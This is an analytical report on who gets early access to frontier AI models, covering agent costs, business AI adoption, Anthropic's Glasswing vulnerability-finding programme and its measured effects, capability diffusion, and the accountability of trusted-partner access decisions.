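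Suppose a firm asks an agent to find and fix a fault in its software. The agent starts with 50,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 100 steps. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 500 tokens of test results. In total it writes 100,000 tokens but reads about 12.4 million, nearly all of them repeats. At list prices the job costs about $103 without caching and $8 with it, excluding any charge for storing the text.

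A heavy task might use 100 such agents at once. The table shows what such a task would cost two imaginary firms, a small one that spends $20,000 a year on technology and a large one that spends $200 million.

| Task | Cost | Share of the small firm's budget | Share of the large firm's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, once, with caching | $803 | 4% | 0.0004% |
| 100 agents, once, without caching | $10,340 | 52% | 0.005% |
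| 100 agents, every working day for a year, with caching | about $201,000 | about 1,000% | 0.1% |

The small firm can afford an occasional heavy task, but a setup mistake could use up half its yearly budget. The large firm can afford to run the task every day and throw away most of the results, and it may also get a discount.

More valuable work tends to use more tokens. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical conversation about a task from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. The work may still be cheap compared with wages. A marketing manager in the same report earns about $80 an hour, so the $8 job costs as much as six minutes of that manager's time.

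### Security approval and skilled staff

By default, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. A hospital or bank with confidential records may not be able to accept that. Eligible customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing, and Anthropic plans a system that will run the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. A large company has lawyers and engineers to arrange this, while a small clinic might go without the model.

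People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, according to Anthropic's March report. The difference was 3 to 4 points after Anthropic controlled for the type of task and other factors. Practice may not explain the whole difference, because Claude judged which conversations succeeded and people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

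### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau has the best data on American employers of all sizes. It splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys each group once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% responded during a special round of AI questions last winter, but that was still about 117,000 businesses.

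In the survey covering October 19 to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In October, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question because of an executive order. The change seems to have made little difference, since the figure was 24.6% just before it and 24.2% just after.

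Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to October 4. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 28% of those with 50 to 99, 21% of those with five to nine, and 23% of those with up to four.

Adoption also varies by industry. In the spring, about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the autumn, about 25% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly above the national average, but nursing and residential care homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

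Europe has a similar pattern. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. In Germany, 23% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 57% of the largest, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). The European figures leave out banks and the smallest firms, so they aren't directly comparable with the American ones.

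Developers can only see how people use their own models. For its March report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in February and sorted them by the occupation that normally involves the task, not by the customer's industry. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website and apps.

### Why the estimates differ

Other studies give much higher figures. In September 2026, 55.9% of businesses in an index by Ramp, which handles business spending, paid for AI. In a McKinsey survey last summer, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) shows that these studies cover different groups of companies. Ramp's index covers only its own customers, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

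The studies also count different things. Ramp counts any payment for AI in a month, even for an unused subscription. It misses free tools and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The Census Bureau counts both free and paid use but asks only about the last two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which probably led many businesses to leave out office work. It now asks about any business function, so its older figures are much lower and can't be compared with the new ones.

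Weighting can matter even more. Imagine a town with nine shops that each employ ten people and one bank that employs 910. If only the bank uses AI, 10% of the town's businesses use it, but 91% of the town's workers are employed by a business that does. This helps explain how three American surveys could produce such different adoption figures within a few weeks of each other, which *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) examines. The Census Bureau counted firms and found about 18%, a second survey asked workers whether they used generative AI for their jobs and found about 41%, and the Atlanta Fed weighted each firm by its number of employees and found about 78%.

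Census Bureau figures are the best guide to how far AI has spread among businesses. In the bureau's data, 18% of firms used AI last winter, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

### Whether the gap is closing

More businesses of every size now use AI, but the gap between small and large firms doesn't seem to be narrowing. From December 2025 to May 2026, use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees. Use among the smallest firms began to rise over the summer, from under 20% in early May to an average of 23% by early October. Over the same period, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from 37% to about 41%.

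Claude use is becoming more even across US states. The five states with the highest use per person had 30% of the total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026, after adjusting for population. Anthropic estimates that at this pace, use per person would be roughly equal across states in five to nine years. Across countries, use is becoming more concentrated, with the top 20 increasing their share from 45% to 48% in the three months to February. These figures cover only Claude, so a country with low Claude use could still be using other companies' models heavily.

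None of these measures shows how much AI each firm uses. The Census survey counts a shop that drafts one advertisement and a bank that runs thousands of agents as one user each. If large firms also use AI more intensively, which is likely given the prices, adoption is more concentrated than the survey suggests.

### Buying AI without changing the work

Most firms that use AI have changed little so far. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their existing tasks, and just 2% had cut jobs because of it.

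Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 69% of their firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. The study came out last winter, when agents were less capable than they are now, so its results may already be out of date.

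Employees can also adopt AI on their own. In a survey of nearly 10,000 German workers, Schlenker, Tisch and Wischniewski (2026) found that 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them often. Workers whose employers had formally introduced AI used it more often, got more training and reported larger productivity gains.

Anthropic shows how far a company can go in adopting AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company produced more code per person, its sales staff each closed more sales, and the same employees got more done after adopting new tools. But people then became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees built tools to keep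 track of it.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a firm with no plan for checking the output will get much less from the same model, though Anthropic is an unusual company with an obvious interest in the result. A firm can buy Fable in minutes, but reorganising a claims department could take a year, so a few weeks of early access would make little difference.

### What trusted-partner status is worth

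A delay that affects every company equally gives none of them an advantage. The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) argue in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that competition suffers mainly when one company gets early access that its rivals can't. An equal delay could still hurt a business that is waiting for the new model to fix a particular fault, and a small company may have to take engineers off other projects to work around it.

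For banks, the advantage is mostly security. A bank that finds its own flaws first can fix them before criminals use them, and may avoid an expensive break-in. It may also reassure corporate clients more easily. Community bankers worried about this advantage when large banks got an early look at Mythos, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. In the spring, several heads of big banks had discussed the model at the White House with Anthropic's executives, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve.

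Software vendors could gain more, because they can sell what they learn. A security company with early access can find flaws that its rivals miss, adapt its product to the new model and advertise the partnership. Rivals without access can lose customers even if their own tools are good. Axios describes access to models as a new source of advantage in an industry where talent, data and infrastructure used to matter most.

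There is little public evidence that early access has changed who wins business. In June, Axios listed as an open question whether companies with access would build products that others couldn't match. Companies' eagerness to join these programmes shows that they expected a benefit, but they may have been afraid of missing out. Showing an effect would require comparing partners' sales, break-ins and customer losses with those of similar firms outside the programmes. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of early access from the advantages that got large companies chosen.

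The advantage of early access is also limited. Because Glasswing allowed only defensive work, a bank could not legitimately have used Mythos Preview to design better loans. Fixes to shared software also protect competitors, and general release lets others start learning. In ordinary conversations, people with six months' experience of Claude succeed only a few percentage points more often than newer users, although practice may matter more in security work.

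The advantage would be larger if officials or developers limited a model to partners for many months, or if the same companies got every new model first. Hayes and colleagues advise businesses to seek early-access relationships and to design systems that can switch between models. The second recommendation is more useful to a small firm, which can switch suppliers without anyone's approval.

### Community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities

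Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 days to act on its plan to get better security tools to small hospitals, banks and utilities. The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, shows the clearest signs of progress. Press reports had linked the name to approving trusted partners, but its published job is to collect reports of flaws, confirm them and help get fixes to the organisations that need them. The White House said Gold Eagle had begun doing all three by mid-July, according to a summary of its announcement in Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). This is the government's own account, and it doesn't show how many fixes reached small hospitals or water companies.

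A list of fixes may help a small organisation more than access to a model would. *Artificial Intelligence & Community Banking*, a page from the Independent Community Bankers of America, reports that community banks rely heavily on outside software suppliers and have small security teams. A bank with two technicians probably can't repair its main accounting system, whatever model it has, so it needs its supplier to find the flaw and send an update. Getting those suppliers into the early-access programmes could protect hundreds of small banks at once.

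But a clearinghouse can't find flaws in a system that nobody has examined, such as a utility's own control software. To find those flaws, the utility needs a capable model and someone to run it. ICBA is working with OpenAI to give community banks education, access and peer support. OpenAI's subsidies for essential services and its half-price offer of Daybreak Blue could help too.

There is still little evidence that many rural hospitals or community banks have used these offers. After the order, ICBA still said it hoped for "equitable access" to federal AI security resources. Advice for small banks is also scarce. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, ICBA complained that the board's examples of AI use mostly reflected large international banks with their own AI engineers, and asked for an example about a community bank.

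## What early access changes and how long the advantage lasts

The effect of early access is easier to measure in software security than in sales or profits. When a company discloses a flaw in its product, it usually publishes a numbered record, called a CVE, that gives the date, the product and the severity of the flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses these records to study Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work with Claude Mythos Preview. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, gathered all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

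### Comparing firms with and without Mythos

Mosk compared 13 American organisations that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that didn't. The 13 were the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which announced on May 19 that it had joined. None of the Chinese firms could have joined, because Anthropic bars them from all its models. They had Chinese AI models, so the study measures what Mythos added beyond the tools other firms already had.

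The study covers the six months before the April launch and the six months after it, and compares how fast each group's disclosures grew. Suppose disclosures tripled at the firms with access and rose by half at the others. The estimated effect would be a doubling, because 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. Mosk's formula does this for all the firms at once:

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Accessᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

N is the number of flaws that firm i published in month t. α is the firm's usual level, and δ captures whatever raised or lowered disclosures everywhere that month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of having the model. ε is what the formula leaves unexplained.

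Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. A typical Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 flaws a month, so this is about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. The firms found more flaws that crash a program, which AI can confirm easily, and more missing permission checks and similar mistakes, which a tester can spot only by understanding what the software is supposed to do.

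The result passed several checks. Testing a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, left the estimate almost unchanged, but those firms had published only ten flaws in total. The result also doesn't seem to come from firms clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22.

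The most direct evidence that Mythos helped comes from the firms' own security teams, which found about 4 flaws a month at the average Glasswing firm before it had access and 32 afterwards. But their findings account for only about a third of the overall rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, including those from individual researchers with no listed employer, few of whom can have had access to Mythos. Better public models, or the attention Glasswing drew to these companies' products, may explain part of the increase.

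Mosk found no measurable slowdown in fixing as disclosures increased. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' discoveries to software companies, records how long each company takes to fix a flaw. Its data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

Both measures leave out flaws that companies had found but not yet disclosed. Anthropic reported that by May 22 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, and a company can fix a flaw without publishing it, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many flaws had yet to be disclosed.

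### Outside researchers and attackers

Many companies pay outside researchers for each flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had reported flaws in 2024 and didn't work for a Glasswing firm. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies, excluding Chinese firms, and were active just as often. Some of the benefit of Mythos may therefore have reached companies that didn't have it.

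For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, the 57% fall came to only about one fewer report every two years. Their reports on that code were already gradually declining in 2025, and Mosk warns that the later fall may partly be a continuation of that trend. Newcomers more than made up for the loss, so outside reports to these firms rose overall.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to other large companies outside China.

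The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number of attacks doesn't. If a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4%. If Mythos then finds 1,000 more that no attacker exploits, the share drops to 0.7%, but the company still faces 14 exploited flaws. The study therefore doesn't show that Glasswing prevented attacks, though it does provide some evidence against the fear that publishing so many flaws would cause a wave of new attacks. Mosk calls the fall suggestive rather than established, because with only 13 Glasswing firms the estimate may be less precise than it looks.

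### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random, and the partners might have found more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos. So Mosk also compared them with 26 large companies outside China that were not launch partners. The estimated rise in that comparison was about 40%.

Much of the difference between 40% and 120% may come from timing. The second comparison stops in May because some of the 26 companies may have joined when Glasswing expanded in June. Even against the Chinese firms, the rise was only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, before growing further over the summer.

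The second comparison group also has a flaw. Mosk counts Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, among the firms without access, but Anthropic's May update describes it as a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs. If other companies in the group also had Mythos early, the 40% figure may be too low. Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May, which shows how little of a company's security work may appear in public records.

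The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Chinese firms couldn't use Mythos or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public in February. After Mosk allowed for the lack of Opus 4.6, the rise he could attribute to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. But a method that gives more weight to the largest firms puts the original estimate at about 210%.

China's disclosure rules are another difficulty for the study. Companies there must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If China had tightened these rules after April, the study would exaggerate the effect of Mythos. Mosk found no sign of this, since disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month. But public data don't include flaws that the authorities kept secret.

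A company's CVE count can also rise without the company finding more flaws. Mozilla used to group memory flaws that its own staff found in Firefox under a single CVE, but now publishes each one separately (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Mozilla isn't one of Mosk's 13 organisations, but a similar change at any of them would look like an effect of Mythos.

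### Why Anthropic's ledger shows so few fixes

VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, judged Glasswing much more harshly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger where Anthropic records flaws its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, but the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called this "a staggering failure".

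The figures are accurate, but most of the 37,966 findings are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Maintainers, who look after open-source projects, can't fix flaws they don't know about. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to them, and they had patched 629. The German outlet KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the lower figure of 217 counts only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix.

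A message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures for May 22, which makes it possible to see the trend.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Some of these were too recent to expect a fix, since Anthropic normally allows maintainers 90 days. Others probably describe no real flaw, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check.

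Garrity's reading of the duplicates is less convincing. They rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which he took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise therefore suggests poor sorting, which still wastes maintainers' time if they receive the same bug twice. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, as KIberblick notes, so both sides have a stake in this dispute.

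Mosk's results and VulnCheck's can both be right because they concern different flaws, fixed by different people. Mosk counted disclosures, mostly of flaws in large companies' own products, which paid engineers fix. The ledger covers open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco fixes in its own products. Monthly disclosures rose from 8.9 before the launch to 9.5 over the summer at the Linux Foundation, the only open-source organisation among Mosk's 13, and from 70 to 671 at Google.

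Anthropic gave a similar explanation in May. Companies had used its Claude Security tool and a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code.

### The work that remains after finding a flaw

Finding possible flaws more cheaply does little for a project with too few people to check and fix them. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a fix into finding a possible flaw, confirming it, preparing the repair, and getting maintainers to review and release it. Suppose that finding a flaw costs $1,000 and the other steps cost $2,000. A model that cuts the first cost to $10 reduces the total by only about a third. False alarms push the total back up, because someone has to examine those too.

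Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has received many false alarms. In May, he examined five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and concluded that only one was a real security flaw, and a minor one. Anthropic later sent him 45 more reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that were public by early November, curl had rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, VulnCheck reported. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many were arriving.

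Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The new service lets maintainers ask for a scan, which gives them more control but leaves more of the checking to them.

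AI can repair flaws as well as find them, but it has been less reliable at repairing them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password company 1Password, describes a test in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair six serious and complex flaws. Both models had a low success rate. Their repairs often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, and the two models are no longer the best available. Even so, an engineer who has to check every line of a repair saves less time than the model's speed suggests.

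### Mozilla's results

Firefox is also open-source, but Mozilla pays engineers to maintain it, and it fared much better than curl. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for version 150 of the browser, over ten times as many as it found with Claude Opus 4.6 for version 148. It rated 180 of the 271 high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April.

Mozilla's preparation mattered as well as the model. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla connected Mythos to its existing automated testing system, which tried out suspected flaws, removed duplicates and passed the results to engineers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, most AI-written security reports to open-source projects had been "unwanted slop". Firefox is also a far larger program than curl, so it probably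 had more flaws left to find.

Mythos didn't find everything. In November OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). An organisation that fixes the flaws one model finds can therefore still be exposed when attackers get a better model.

### Anthropic's early claims

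When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said it had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. It could show outsiders very few of them, because publishing a flaw before maintainers fix it would help attackers. Later evidence supports the claim that the flaws were real more strongly than the claim that they were severe.

By May, outside security firms and Anthropic's staff had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos rated as high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those examined. Maintainers were even more sceptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

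Garrity also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but Glasswing was meant to fix flaws before attackers used them, so the number would also be low if it succeeded.

### How long the head start lasted

Fable 5 reached the public on June 9, 2026, 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after the company's own staff began using that model. Many partners started using Mythos Preview in March, so their head start was between 63 and 105 days.

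These dates describe the head start in general abilities better than the one in hacking. Fable 5 filtered security requests, so its release did not give the public everything Glasswing partners had. The head start in hacking depended more on what other developers released.

One measure of that is ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build working attacks on software flaws. The score is the percentage of attack goals a model achieves. Mosk reports these results, mainly from CAISI:

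| Model | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | Chosen partners | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | Anyone, as an open-weight model | 21.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Glasswing launch and scored about 70% as high as Mythos Preview. The two were slightly closer on a test with 898 real flaws, where Mythos Preview built working attacks for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. Glasswing partners therefore had a clear but fairly modest advantage over a defender using GPT-5.5, if OpenAI's safeguards let that defender use the model's full ability.

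Their advantage over someone with a freely downloadable model was much larger. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

If that lag stayed the same, an open-weight Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

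More recent evidence suggests that attackers may not need to match it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM 5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before Firefox users receive the update. GLM 5.3 used these fixes to identify the underlying flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. Such an attack took about $1,000 of computing and could steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a web page.

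The experiment shows that every flaw Mythos Preview helps Mozilla fix can briefly become a target for a much weaker model. Mozilla has released Firefox updates more often since September, which should shorten the time each flaw is exposed. The experiment doesn't show that GLM 5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, because a fix shows where to look, which makes working backwards from it easier than finding an unknown flaw.

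### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offered a general explanation for this pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better methods and cheaper chips steadily reduce the cost of training a model with a given ability, so developers with small budgets can train models that only the richest could afford before, and the ability spreads to more and more people. But the richest developers benefit from the same savings and can spend the money on a more capable model, so they are usually the first to reach the next ability.

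Suppose that a new ability costs $90 million to develop and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. It costs $30 million after one year and $10 million after two, so a developer with a budget of $10 million gets it two years after the leader. If the leader spends another $90 million at that point, it can build something that would have cost $810 million at the start. The delay depends on how much more the leader spends and how fast costs fall:

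delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

When a leader's budget is nine times a follower's and costs fall by a factor of three each year, the lead lasts two years. But followers can also learn from published research or train on a leading model's answers, so they may catch up sooner.

Pilz, Heim and Brown expected the leaders' advantage to give society some time to prepare, because the leaders can discover a dangerous ability and build defences before it spreads. Glasswing is an attempt to do this. But a lead doesn't protect anyone by itself. An attacker can break into a hospital with any model that can defeat the hospital's software, even if Anthropic has a better one. The better model helps the hospital only if someone has already used it to fix that software.

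### When a head start helps defenders

The value of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix before others can find them, and how many remain. Suppose two software projects each have 400 flaws that a new model can find. Paid engineers at a company fix 30 a week in one, and volunteers fix two a week in the other. Users take three weeks to install a fix. The table shows what happens if attackers get an equally good model after nine weeks, the time from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, or after 30 weeks, about the longest lag in UK AISI's estimate.

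| Project | Head start | Fixed and installed | Fixed but not installed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 9 weeks | 180 | 90 | 130 |
| Company | 30 weeks | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers | 9 weeks | 12 | 6 | 382 |
| Volunteers | 30 weeks | 54 | 6 | 340 |

Without a head start, attackers could look for all 400 flaws in either project. A nine-week head start protects the company's users from nearly half of them, and a 30-week head start protects them from all of them. The 90 flaws in the middle column are the most exposed, since attackers can use the published fixes as a guide. Schneier (2026), a security expert commenting on Mozilla's results in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, similarly thinks the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the updates to users quickly.

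The volunteers gain little from either head start. The real figures for open-source software are closer to the volunteers' than to the company's. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 23 a week across all projects. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more. Removing false alarms and duplicates would shorten the queue, but the thousands of suspected flaws that nobody has reviewed would lengthen it.

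Such a project would benefit more from extra people than from extra time. If donors paid for enough engineers to raise the volunteers' pace from two fixes a week to 20, users would have 120 fixes installed after nine weeks. At the old pace, they would have 54 after 30 weeks.

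## Who answers for access decisions

Whoever grants some organisations early access also decides which ones go without it. A hospital supplier that is refused access to Mythos may want to know why, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an organisation answerable if it has to explain its decisions, and accountable only if the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty.

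### Five tests of accountability

A refused applicant needs criteria it could read in advance, reasons for the refusal, a record of who decided and on what evidence, a way to appeal, and someone able to overrule the decision. The table compares four decisions on these five points. The last decision concerns an ordinary research grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) under the agency's long-standing rules.

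| | Anthropic's security programme | US trusted-partner process | June 12 export-control letter | NSF research grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, since October, with wide discretion | None | Public laws, but no published safety threshold | Yes |
| Stated reasons | General factors, not necessarily the one that decided the case | None required | No details of the security concern | Reviewers' comments go to the applicant |
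| Record | No full public list of members | Secret list and framework | Unpublished evaluation | Public list of awards |
| Appeal | No formal appeal; applicants can reapply after seven days | None known | Narrow grounds for a court challenge | Applicants can ask NSF to reconsider |
| Who can overrule | Anthropic's management | The President, or Congress by passing a law | The Commerce Secretary, the President or a court | A more senior NSF official |

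The research grant does best, but NSF aims to decide within about six months. That would be far too slow for early access to a model like Mythos Preview, whose public successor came out nine weeks later. An appeal against a refusal would have to be decided within days to be useful.

The trusted-partner process is the least accountable, and developers know as little about its rules as applicants do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on June 26 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the government's framework, according to a Semafor report cited by IAPP. If it wins, applicants may see some criteria.

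### Why a refused applicant has little recourse

A company that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away has almost no legal claim. American businesses can generally choose their customers unless they discriminate on grounds such as race or break competition law.

An organisation that officials leave off the trusted-partner list can't base a legal claim on the White House order, because Section 5(c) rules that out. Presidents put this clause in almost every executive order, so it isn't a sign of special secrecy. But many orders carry out laws that give people rights separate from the order, and this one cites no such law for trusted partners.

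A rejected applicant would therefore need another legal basis. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but normally only final ones. The developer and the government choose partners together, and each can say the other decided. Their accounts of the GPT-5.6 release already differ, so the applicant might not know whom to sue.

A constitutional claim usually needs evidence of officials' motives. Officials' own statements helped Anthropic convince Judge Lin that the government had punished it for its criticism. An applicant that never gets a reply has no such statements to show a judge.

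Export-control orders are also hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion LegalTech, the Fable customer that sued in June, argued instead that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It also proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments of models, because the NSA's director currently helps both set and apply the hacking threshold. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The published criteria would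 help a refused applicant more, because the centres would review models rather than refusals.

### Favouritism towards political allies

Fears of political favouritism rest mostly on motive and opportunity. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples. Besides a party committee getting a model before an election, it imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. It also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release.

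The closest evidence of favouritism comes from the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, although two courts disagreed on whether officials had punished the company for its speech. Even if they had, the case concerns a supplier, not the choice of early users. While fighting Anthropic in court, the administration also lifted the export controls on the company's models and approved more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

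If officials published the names of accepted and refused organisations, researchers could test the charge by comparing applicants of similar size and importance to see whether donors to the president's party did better. Because the list is secret, researchers can't make this comparison and officials can't use it to clear themselves.

### Entrenchment of large firms

There is better evidence that the process favours large firms, but it doesn't show that the process has protected them from competition yet. Most of Anthropic's first named partners were very large companies, and the White House largely left smaller developers out of the preview of its framework, as Stan reports.

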